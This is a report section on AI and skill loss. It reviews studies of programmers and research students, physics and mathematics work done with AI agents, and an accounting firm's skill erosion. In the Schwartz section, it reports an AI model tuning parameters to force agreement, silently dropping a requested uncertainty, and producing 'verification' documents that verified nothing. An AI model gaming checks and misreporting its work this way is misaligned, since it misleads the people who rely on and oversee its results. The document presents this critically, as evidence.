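Several later experiments from 2026 found similar results, though some of the effects are small. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in the programming language C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the tasks, and those with an ordinary web search scored 69 per cent. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the web search group 53 per cent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. Both groups' scores fell about equally, so the ChatGPT group had presumably learned less to begin with.

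Some of those questions concerned details of the students' own solutions, which a good programmer might well forget. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI help improved coding but did not significantly affect how much the beginners retained, either immediately afterward or a week later.

Coding agents, which edit a program directly instead of suggesting code in a chat window, leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent, and half had a chatbot that would only show short, generic examples of code. The agent's users produced better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Its former users did slightly better,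 apparently because they started with a more complete game, but they did worse after adjustment for that head start.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found smaller differences. In the experiment, 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot, then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written themselves, and were 20 per cent faster. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 programmers that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

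*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a general skill. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. They were randomly assigned no AI, cheap AI or expensive AI. Each request to the AI revealed the position of one object and cost part of a point, and points were worth money. Once the AI was gone, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had used cheap AI took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group that had never had AI. The share of time people had spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they had asked did not.

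Other studies have found no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it and left no detectable loss of skill afterwards. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found that students' marks in assessments without AI were not related to how often they used it or how they used it. The course is a more realistic setting than a laboratory, but AI use was not randomly assigned. Able students may use AI more, for instance, which could hide some harm.

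The average effect of access to AI therefore ranges from undetectable to fairly large. It is probably largest when people can get a complete answer with no effort and have no other reason to think about the problem.

### Short sessions, low stakes and older models

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show never-skilling over a career. The longest exposure in the three main trials was four school sessions. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and don't know whether the effect would last for hours, but they cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses after undergraduates used AI in their coursework. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of how people use AI products cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

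Low stakes are a serious problem for the findings on persistence. People who earn the same whether they try or not may give up on a fractions problem much sooner than an engineer would give up on a fault that has taken down a website. The logic-puzzle players earned money for correct answers and their accuracy did not fall, though that experiment differed in many other ways. Low stakes can't explain every result, because the Turkish students' exam scores counted towards their grades.

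The experiments all used models older than today's best, and more accurate models could do either less harm or more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and studies of ChatGPT-4. Both models are so dated that this result is weak evidence about the effects of agents that can write a whole program.

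Nearly all the participants were also new to what they were learning, or were doing something they rarely do, so the trials don't show what happens when an expert hands familiar work over to AI. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but slow their learning of new skills, which would fit both this trial and the company's estimate that AI can make some tasks 80 per cent faster.

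### Evidence on working engineers

A summary line on Lenharo's June 2026 Nature article said that AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". The article's evidence about engineers is Shen and Tamkin's trial. The trial recruited working engineers, but it measured how much they learned about an unfamiliar library, not whether their existing skills had declined.

No study seems to have tested professional engineers' unaided skills before they adopted AI and again some years later. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed a group for six months, but it examined how they experienced the tools. It also questions whether findings from students apply to professionals, who deal with old code, unclear requirements and real consequences when software fails.

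The remaining evidence is mostly engineers' self-reports. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they read documentation less often when they use AI, and learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described learning with AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. They also asked senior colleagues fewer questions about syntax and libraries, and mainly asked about business rules and the overall design. In the first-person essay *Stack Underflow* (2026), Malouf asks how an engineer can manage work that he is forgetting how to do.

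These self-reports are believable, but they can't show how large the loss is, because both pilots and the Turkish students have misjudged their own skill.

### Whether coding skill matters when AI writes the code

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of new code at Google is now AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from about half in late 2025. An engineer there may never need to write Trio code by hand, and could reasonably think the quiz tests an obsolete skill.

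Some of the old skill is probably obsolete. Anthropic expects remembering the exact syntax of functions to matter less than designing whole systems, so the quiz gave syntax little weight. It concentrated on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts, which engineers need to judge code written by other people or by AI. The engineers who used AI did worst on finding faults, the skill that matters most when deciding whether to approve code. Singh and colleagues add that engineers have to take over when the assistant fails or is unavailable.

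In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who code with AI, all but one respondent had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only a quarter thoroughly read every line before running it. Roughly one in ten of those with up to seven years' experience did so, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Experience may teach people to read code carefully, or careless programmers may leave the profession sooner. If experience does teach careful reading, juniors who learn with AI might not acquire the habit, although the survey can't show this.

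There is also some evidence that ordinary coding skill matters less once an agent does the work. In the game-building experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether or not they had the agent. But among students who used the agent, those who knew more did not build better games and were no better than novices at adding features afterwards. The game was small, and the agent could nearly finish it alone. Knowledge should make more difference in a large system where the agent gets something wrong, but the experiment didn't test that.

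To test whether engineers still need to be able to program without AI, researchers could measure that skill, then ask the engineers to approve or reject AI-written changes to a large program, some with planted faults. If the skilled engineers caught many more faults than the less skilled ones, the skill would still be worth teaching. If a second AI system caught nearly all the faults that the skilled engineers did, employers would have much less reason to pay for the skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* raises a similar doubt about decomposition, the skill of breaking a large problem into smaller ones. Engineers do less of it with AI, and nobody yet knows how much they need it to direct the AI well.

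## Research students in physics and mathematics who work with AI agents

Whether people still need to work without AI is a harder question for a university with doctoral students than for a software company, which mainly wants working software. The university takes on students partly to get research done, but also to teach them to do research without a supervisor. If an AI agent completes a student's project, the research gets done but the student may not learn how to do it. Scientists have argued about this since early 2026, mostly from experience and principle, with very little measurement.

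### What students learn from a doctoral project

In *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post on the website of the AI company Anthropic, the Harvard theoretical physicist Matthew Schwartz described how theory students usually progress. First-year students mostly take courses. In their second year they start a well-defined project that their supervisor knows can be done, often a follow-up to an earlier study. Later they take on open-ended problems, where they have to choose their own direction and sometimes discover that they were asking the wrong question.

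The early projects give students a lot of practice at finding errors. Suppose a student's formula and a simulation disagree by a factor of two. Either could be wrong, or the student may have misread a convention in somebody else's paper. To find out, the student checks the units, prints intermediate results and tries special cases with known answers. Students who have done this many times begin to sense that a graph looks wrong before they can explain why. They also need this sense to choose questions, because researchers can't test every idea in full and have to guess which ones are worth months of work. Schwartz calls the ability to guess well "taste".

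Much of this is tacit knowledge. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, David Hogg (2026) of New York University notes that astrophysicists have a large body of folklore about how to observe, process data and organise projects, much of which never appears in print. He argues that nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading and taking classes. Repeating known measurements isn't enough either, because students must also learn to plan a new one and explain how it relates to earlier work.

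### Particle physics analyses by AI agents

An analysis of data from a particle collider often takes up most of a student's doctorate. The student picks something to measure, reads how others have measured similar things, uses simulations to decide which collisions to keep, and estimates every important source of uncertainty. They then "unblind" the analysis by looking at the real data, which they had kept hidden from themselves so that they couldn't adjust the method to get a result they liked.

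In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do all of this on public data from two colliders at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The physicists supplied a short description of the goal. One agent divided the work into phases and passed each to other agents, and separate agents reviewed every phase before the next began. Humans oversaw the work mainly at the unblinding step. One of the results, on how jets of particles branch, was the first measurement of its kind with data from the older collider.

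The physicists also gave the agents written instructions on how an analysis proceeds and on the field's conventions. A research group normally teaches these things to a new student over several years, without writing most of them down. Evidently, some of this seemingly tacit knowledge could be written down.

Moreno and colleagues say that a specialist skimming the agents' reports would typically take them for the work of a junior graduate student or an expert in a hurry. That is a modest standard, and they checked only two of the results more closely for correctness. They present the other analyses as demonstrations and insist that experts must check and understand any result before anyone treats it as science.

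### The errors Schwartz caught

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation of the kind he would give a second-year student. It involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from a collision between electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down at one of its possible values, and the project was to fix the prediction there. Schwartz chose it because he was confident he could do it himself. He allowed himself to give Claude written instructions but not to edit files or paste in his own calculations.

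Within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional until he read it closely. These are some of the problems he found:

| What Claude had done | What Schwartz did about it |
|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters until the plots agreed, without finding the underlying mistake | Questioned a term that looked wrong to him |
| Dropped one of the three kinds of uncertainty he had asked for, then smoothed the curve | Decided that he would have to check every step himself |
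| Copied the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it | Missed it at first, then spent hours confirming that it was the problem |
| Written "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper | Pointed out that they verified nothing |
| Asserted how one kind of radiation affects the C-parameter | Asked for a derivation from scratch, which gave a different answer |

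Claude could usually correct a mistake once Schwartz had identified it, but he had to tell it which standard checks to run. Each check took Claude about five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks. Schwartz also had models from OpenAI and Google check the work. The three models caught some of one another's errors, but in a few places all of them missed the same terms.

The finished paper contains a new theorem. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a second-year student. By these estimates, giving the project to a student is the slowest way to get the result, so the main reason to do it is to train the student.

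This is one physicist's account of one project, published by the company that makes Claude. Nobody repeated the project with a less experienced supervisor, so we can't tell from it how much expertise was necessary. Still, a second-year student would probably have missed an error that a specialist took hours to confirm. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) describes a similar experience. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Claude to solve a hard problem about rotating black holes, and it wrote an impressive-looking paper. When she read the paper, she realised that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way.

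Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and later models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Schwartz extrapolated that AI would reach the level of a doctoral graduate or postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027.

### Two students with equal papers

Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a different lesson from Schwartz's project. In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, Karamanis (2026) imagines a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that would take the professor a month or two and should take a beginner about a year. Alice reads papers with a pencil in hand, gets confused and slowly works things out. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, explain the statistics, fix his code and write the final article.

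Alice and Bob have similar weekly meetings with the professor, and each publishes a sound, unremarkable paper after minor revisions. At the end of the year, Alice can follow an unfamiliar paper, write her own analysis and notice when a graph is wrong. Without the agent, Bob can do no more than he could when he arrived. In this report's terms, Bob is a case of never-skilling, and his paper gives him false proficiency.

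Karamanis uses AI agents himself and doesn't want to ban them. He sees no harm in using one to look up a command or test an idea in conversation, but he objects to letting it choose the method or decide what the data mean. He thinks his colleagues get good results with agents because they learned to do the work first, and that without AI they would be slower but still able to do it. On this view, Schwartz could catch Claude's errors because he had spent decades doing similar calculations by hand.

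Karamanis argues that better models will let a competent supervisor take on more problems but won't remove the need for one, contrary to the common reply that the errors will disappear as models improve. He may be right about physics for now, but Schwartz's experience with a single 2025 model can't establish whether this will hold for future models.

Karamanis decided what Bob would learn, so the story of Alice and Bob explains the worry but isn't evidence that students like Bob learn nothing. Some of its details suggest that a real Bob would probably learn something. Bob asks the agent to explain methods, and in the trial by Shen and Tamkin, engineers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI. He also spends two weeks tracking down a factor-of-two error, which sounds like the practice he is supposed to have missed. He would probably still learn less than Alice,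 and how much less would depend on what he asked the agent to do.

### Hogg's case for putting students first

Karamanis took his view of what a doctorate is for from Hogg, whose paper appeared a month earlier. Sokol reports that a talk at New York University in September 2025 prompted Hogg's paper. The speaker had an AI system generate whole research papers on a screen behind him, and told an audience of mostly graduate students that graduate students were no longer necessary. Matthew Daunt, a graduate student in the audience, told Hogg "I'm not cattle" when they met straight afterwards.

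Hogg argues that a professor should give a student a task only if the student will benefit from doing it. He objects to the remark that AI can do something "better than a graduate student" because it treats students as labour. He accepts that a calculator does long division better than a twelve-year-old, who needn't do much of it after learning the idea. But he thinks doctoral students should be writing code, reading papers and plotting results.

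He believes this applies especially to astrophysics because nothing practical depends on its answers, such as whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He adds that anyone able to earn a doctorate in astrophysics could earn enough elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers sooner. People who become astrophysicists anyway must therefore want to do the work, not just know the results.

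That last step is weak. Hogg admits that it assumes astrophysicists make rational career choices, and some of them plainly do care about the answers. Garraffo told Sokol that she loves "to chase the truth", and that if AI finds it faster, astronomers should use AI. She thought it narcissistic to hold back so that people could feel they had made the discovery.

Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. If astrophysicists let AI do the research, by his estimate it could complete projects about 100,000 times as fast as a capable human team. People would be left reading the results, and eventually nobody would be an astrophysicist. If astrophysicists banned AI, they would have to police one another and would violate academic freedom. He tentatively suggests asking an AI system only for the kind of help one would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author. Such a colleague might help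 speed up some code, for instance, but wouldn't write it.

His argument combines a moral claim, that students matter more than short-term results, with a factual one, that people can't become astrophysicists unless they do the work themselves. Someone could accept the moral claim and still think that students will learn well with AI. Studies of students' skills could in principle settle the factual claim but not the moral one.

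### Replies to Hogg and Karamanis

József Vass replied to both of them in *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them — The System Is Not!* in April 2026. Vass describes the reply as the result of a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6. He argues that science exists to produce knowledge and that training new scientists is a means to that end. He adds that governments would have good reason to stop paying for astrophysics if its results really didn't matter.

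Vass also blames universities for Bob's situation, arguing that supervisors depend on poorly paid students to advance their own research and then describe the work as training. In Vass's view, a university should admit fewer people and expect them to arrive competent, and Bob should never have been admitted if he can't tell that an AI system has invented coefficients.

That is a very high standard. Schwartz, an expert on the subject, at first overlooked the error in the central formula, so hardly anyone with only a bachelor's degree could have caught it. Stricter admissions would also shift the problem to undergraduates, who have chatbots too and would have to become competent somehow. Vass concedes much of what Karamanis fears. Vass would ban AI for everyone without a doctorate if the ban could be enforced, because beginners are more likely to use it to hide the gaps in their understanding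 than to fill them. The two disagree mainly about what science is for and whether supervisors deserve their role, and much less about how beginners learn.

Moreno and colleagues disagree with Karamanis more directly. They say that particle physicists write thousands of lines of code for each analysis, most of it similar to code in dozens of earlier analyses, using software with poor or outdated documentation. They argue that after a short initial period, this work teaches students little and takes time away from physics, and that an agent could do the coding while students worked on new methods and checked results. Schwartz also called it a relief to hand over the "grunt work", although he acknowledged that students do much of their learning through it.

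Karamanis replies that nobody can tell in advance which drudgery is useful. An afternoon spent on a bug may teach a student something about the data that matters only three years later, on another problem. Both sides could be partly right, since a student's first analysis probably teaches a great deal and the fourth much less. The important question is then how long the "brief initial learning phase" has to be, which Moreno and colleagues don't measure. The time saved helps students only if they spend it on physics. Karamanis points out that universities reward doctoral students for publishing more papers, so a student may use the time to produce three papers instead of one.

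Astronomers have already handed over a lot of technical work, apparently without ruining their field. Hogg explains that a defence contractor built and operated the Gaia space telescope, and a separate group processes its data. Most astronomers just download the finished measurements. He thinks this is great in many ways because it has opened the subject to more people. He also thinks that a data scientist who has taken an astronomy class may now be better prepared to analyse Gaia data than an astronomer who has taken a data science class. This supports the case for handing over routine work, but astronomers who use Gaia data still do the analysis, which agents can now take over.

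*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (Rao, 2026) offers the most hopeful reply. It makes two deliberately extreme assumptions, that astrophysicists are so busy writing papers that they no longer do astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do original research. AI would then free people to do original research, which is the part that matters. The second assumption already looks doubtful, given the new measurement by Moreno and colleagues' agents and the theorem in Schwartz's paper. If AI can do the research too, there is no part of the work that students can concentrate on and be sure AI won't take over.

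### What is left to learn when a computer can certify a proof

Physicists have no program that can certify a calculation like Schwartz's, because much of the difficulty is deciding which approximations apply. Mathematicians, however, can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a computer then checks that each step follows from the ones before.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

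In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling the entire proof, which filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, on computers at the University of Waterloo. He confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and checked it again with a second, independently written program. The proof passed every test, as did a version of about 76,000 lines released five days later. Nobody has to search such a proof for a faulty step, much as nobody repeats a calculator's long division by hand.

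People still have to check that the computer has verified the right theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines of Lean that state the results. Alpöge's proof also covers relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, some of which have extra zeros that the hypothesis isn't meant to include. A strict inequality in the statement excludes them, and the statement would be false with a "less than or equal to" sign instead. Another small slip might leave a statement that is true but much weaker than the famous one, and a computer would still certify it. A reader needs to know some number theory to notice the difference, though far less than it takes to prove the theorem.

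Understanding why the theorem is true takes much longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove. Four months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had warned in a lecture that a major result might soon be proved and verified without anyone being able to explain it, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026). The Riemann proof came close to this, although Alpöge contributed some of the ideas and intends to explain the rest.

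Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He explained his methods poorly, and other mathematicians left the field. He concluded that they had wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not just know the answers. Timothy Gowers fears that AI could drive people out of most of mathematics in the same way, leaving a vast literature that no group of people understands. Daniel Litt is more optimistic. He thinks that if mathematicians had a library of every proof, with guides who could explain them, they would rush in and start asking questions.

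Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. They expect mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement, vision and communication, and they want universities to assess students more through talks and oral examinations. But it isn't clear that anyone can develop good judgement without years of trying to prove things. Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool he might need for it. We therefore can't infer much from his success with Claude about whether someone who had trained with AI from the start could have steered it as well.

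Students who work with AI agents might miss the kind of training Peter Sarnak gave Jacob Tsimerman at Princeton. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how Sarnak gave him one very hard problem after another. Each time, Tsimerman would come back after a few months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak wanted him to find out what makes hard problems hard, and thinks people learn this much better by trying and failing than by being told.

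A student can still learn from a problem that AI has already solved. At twelve, Tsimerman spent hours at a blackboard on a competition problem whose answer the organisers knew. But a student would need the discipline not to look at the AI's solution, and couldn't publish the result as a discovery. Understanding AI notes that AI can increasingly solve the kind of manageable problems that supervisors traditionally give to beginners. Students may therefore find it harder to be the first to prove something, which is how Tsimerman came to believe that he could do research.

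AI also helps some students learn. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether an unfamiliar technique was relevant to his work. AI now points him to the right pages, and he reads them with more motivation because he knows he needs them. He asks AI to prove things only after he has worked out what the project is and which methods to use.

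### Why Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students

Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026, has stopped taking graduate students. His stated reason is their career prospects, not any harm AI has done to their training. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and worries that a student who starts a conventional project now would be preparing for a career that may not exist. He told Quanta Magazine that he wouldn't know what to do with a student who wasn't "very AI motivated".

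Tsimerman's decision is evidence of what one leading mathematician expects, not of any loss of skill. He has acted on this expectation himself by joining OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, expects mathematicians to keep producing new theories while AI fills in technical details. The Riemann proof, four months later, fits Tsimerman's forecast better than Deng's, although a mathematician still chose the approach.

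If many supervisors followed Tsimerman, even students who had never relied on AI could fail to become mathematicians, because nobody would be teaching them. Lord described something similar in Yugoslavia, where young singers had fewer reasons to learn once their audiences had gone. Teaching students to use AI more carefully would not prevent this.

### Evidence on researchers' own skills

Karamanis, Schwartz and Vass cite no study that tested scientists before and after they started working with AI, and such a study may not exist. The astrophysicists Sokol interviewed described fears and personal experience. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado warned that if young researchers never build their skills, in fifty years "nobody will know how to do anything". Sokol also offered anonymity to graduate students at the Center for Astrophysics, but only one came forward. That student used AI but doubted that it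 could replace students so easily.

Deskilling among established researchers has received less attention than never-skilling among students. By March 2026 Schwartz was doing all his research with AI and hadn't compiled a program himself from the command line in months. He said he was learning constantly, and he had gone back to writing his own papers because it helped him think. He may have lost nothing important, but his impression isn't enough to show that, because pilots and school students have both misjudged their own skills.

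In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at one German campus three times over about six months, and gave them four mathematical problems each time. The participants were volunteers from the campus's mailing lists, classes and labs, and were not selected as researchers in physics or mathematics, so the study does not supply the missing measurements.

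The group also changed between surveys. It had 21 people in the first, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, so at least 15 people in the second survey were new, and at least 13 of the 36 did not take part in the third. The share using AI every day rose from 52 to 96 per cent, but some of that rise may be due to different people answering.

The researchers scored the answers to four problems of increasing difficulty. On the first, a simple percentage problem, 95 per cent of answers were correct. The share was 81 per cent on the second, 67 per cent on the third and 48 per cent on the last, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. The first three figures correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last to 11 out of 23, so they may not all describe the same group.

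Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the scores don't measure unassisted performance. The "verification bottleneck" in the title refers mainly to how confident participants felt that they could prove an answer correct, but the study didn't test whether they could. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made anyone better or worse at mathematics. Hümmer and colleagues call the results exploratory.

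Schwartz's project could provide material for a more direct test, because Claude went through more than 110 versions of the paper and Schwartz now knows what was wrong with many of them. Researchers could randomly assign students in the same field to do their first project by hand or with an agent. In the students' third year, the researchers could give them an early version of the paper and count how many of the errors each student found without AI. The assignment should be random because students who choose to work by hand may be more careful to begin with. If the two groups did equally well, Moreno and colleagues would have a strong case for handing over the coding.

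## Why organisations let skills lapse

Physicists and mathematicians argue openly about which skills their students should learn, but in many workplaces nobody makes that decision, and years can pass before anyone notices that a skill has gone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case at an accounting firm in Northern Europe. The researchers had gone to study automation in general, and found accountants struggling to do by hand what software had done for them for seven years.

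### An accounting firm withdraws its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of other companies. Part of its work is accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. Accounting and tax rules differ in AccComp's country, so accountants have to track both sets of figures and the difference between them. If they neglect the difference for a few years, it becomes very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

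In 2008 AccComp began using a program that calculated depreciation, incorporated changes in the law and produced a report in the layout of the official tax form. In 2015 managers replaced both this program and the main accounting system with one system for the whole company. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for keeping up with the old program and the rules left soon afterwards.

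Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the program had always recorded them. Amy, one of the accountants, said "we kind of didn't even know" that it did. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

Both deskilling and never-skilling seem to have occurred. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and had plenty of experience with fixed assets, but she was now unsure how to do the work. Amy and her colleague Mary had joined the department around the time the program arrived. They could handle ordinary depreciation but had never fully mastered the difficult cases.

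### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops:

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Accountants do the work attentively, get better at it, and find it less of a burden |
| Reliance | Accountants hand the work to the software, which relieves the burden at once |
| Individual skill erosion | Accountants who rely on the software become complacent, pay less attention and lose skill; working by hand gets harder, so they rely on the software more |
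| Organisational skill erosion | Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers become complacent and stop enforcing training; accountants then pay even less attention |

Practice and software both reduce the burden of accountants' work, but practice takes much longer. Once software has reduced that burden, accountants have little reason to practise, and the two loops that erode their skills can continue for years.

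The accountants had also lost the feedback that might have warned them. Before 2008 they often had to answer the tax agency's questions about errors and unclear entries. The software's reports had few errors, so the questions nearly stopped. When one arrived, the software suggested a reply, and Mary recalled copying and pasting it. The software also provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. Knowing they could look them up may even have made the accountants more comfortable with not understanding the work.

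As a safeguard, AccComp appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. But managers only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never tested their knowledge of fixed assets. Amy often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software already did what the trainer was explaining. Managers saw accurate reports and time savings, which showed how well the accountants performed with the software. The head of the unit discovered the problem only when she asked about the source of some figures in a tax report and an accountant replied that they came from the software's report.

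The accountants eventually recovered much of the skill. They worked backwards from old client files, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. Managers also made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

This account is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers began their study after the software had gone and never tested anyone's skill, so they can't say how much each accountant had lost or when. The loops are a plausible explanation of one case, adapted from a general pattern in management theory. Nobody has measured how strong each loop is.

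It is also unclear whether AccComp was wrong to let the skill lapse. The software saved time for seven years, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't compare that saving with the effort of relearning the work. AccComp's clearer mistake was to withdraw the software without knowing how much the accountants depended on it.

Managers elsewhere may now be more alert to deskilling. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw it. But managers who notice it may still decide that preventing it costs too much.

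### When practice costs the firm more than it gains

Suppose a firm could keep a worker in practice for $4,000 a year, including the time away from other work. The automated system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and a failure would cost the firm $1 million unless the worker averted it. Regular practice raises the worker's chance of averting the loss by 30 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how a well-informed firm could decide against practice:

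- **Gain to the firm:** 0.01 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $3,000 a year. Practice costs $4,000, so the firm declines.
- **Gain to everyone:** if clients, patients or passengers would lose another $1 million in the same failure, the total gain is $6,000 a year. Practice is then worth $2,000 more than it costs, but the firm still declines, because half of the gain goes to other people.

If the firm had to fully compensate outsiders harmed by lapsed skills, it would choose to pay for practice. A regulator could also require practice, as aviation authorities do with simulator training.

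But letting a skill lapse can be the right decision for everyone. If the system's chance of failure halved to 0.5 per cent, the total gain would fall to $3,000 and practice would no longer be worth its cost. The 30 points are usually the hardest figure to estimate, because firms need to know how well people cope with and without practice. Firms may also underestimate the chance of failure by counting only breakdowns. AccComp's program never broke down, but the accountants lost it when managers simplified the company's systems. A firm could also lose a system because the supplier raises its prices or goes out of business.

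### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Singh and colleagues' *Managing the Human Fallback* models how a firm would divide practice among its workers. The firm plans over two periods and decides how much of each job to send through the worker instead of leaving it to AI. The paper concentrates on workers who are worse at the task than functioning AI, so involving them lowers output today. When AI fails, these workers have to do the task alone, and they do it better if they have stayed involved.

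The model includes a formula for how much involvement is needed to keep a worker's skill level:

share of work needed = γ / (φπ + γ)

π is the chance that AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast the worker learns. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set π at 0.45, γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, which gives a share of 57 per cent. If AI failed only 1 per cent of the time, the share would be 98 per cent. Workers in the model learn partly by dealing with failures, so they need to be involved much more when failures are rare. But the firm then has less reason to involve them, because it will rarely need their skill.

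If workers can't change jobs, a firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and bringing them up to a useful level adds relatively little to their wages. The firm stops giving them practice once they are good enough to serve as a backup.

The result can reverse when workers can move between firms that pay the same market wage. Workers then prefer a job that builds their skill, because greater skill will raise their future pay. This matters most to workers who are already nearly as good as AI, so a firm may give them more practice to attract them. If workers respond only weakly to differences in how much practice jobs offer, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, because departing workers take their skill with them.

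Singh and colleagues did not test their model on real firms. They also assume that workers who are at least as good as AI keep their skill however little they practise, so the model can't show what would happen to highly skilled specialists who stop doing a task. The modelled firm considers only its own revenue, so it would ignore the losses to other people in the $4,000 example.

### How juniors have paid for their training

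A firm has even less reason to train a beginner than to keep an expert in practice, because the beginner may leave as soon as they become useful. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that if a skill is useful to many employers, a rival can hire the trained worker without having paid for the training. He concluded that trainees would pay for such training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learned.

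Junior lawyers do this by reviewing contracts. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review. This covers the associate's salary and gives the firm a return on training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in exchange for training. The surgical residents described earlier lost practice in a similar way, because a surgeon with a robot no longer needed their help to operate.

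In Garicano and Rayo's model (*Training in the Age of AI*, 2025), trainees can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. The employer prefers to teach slowly to get more work out of them. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two opposite effects of AI on this arrangement. AI raises the level of knowledge trainees need before their work is worth anything, but it may also make fully trained people more productive.

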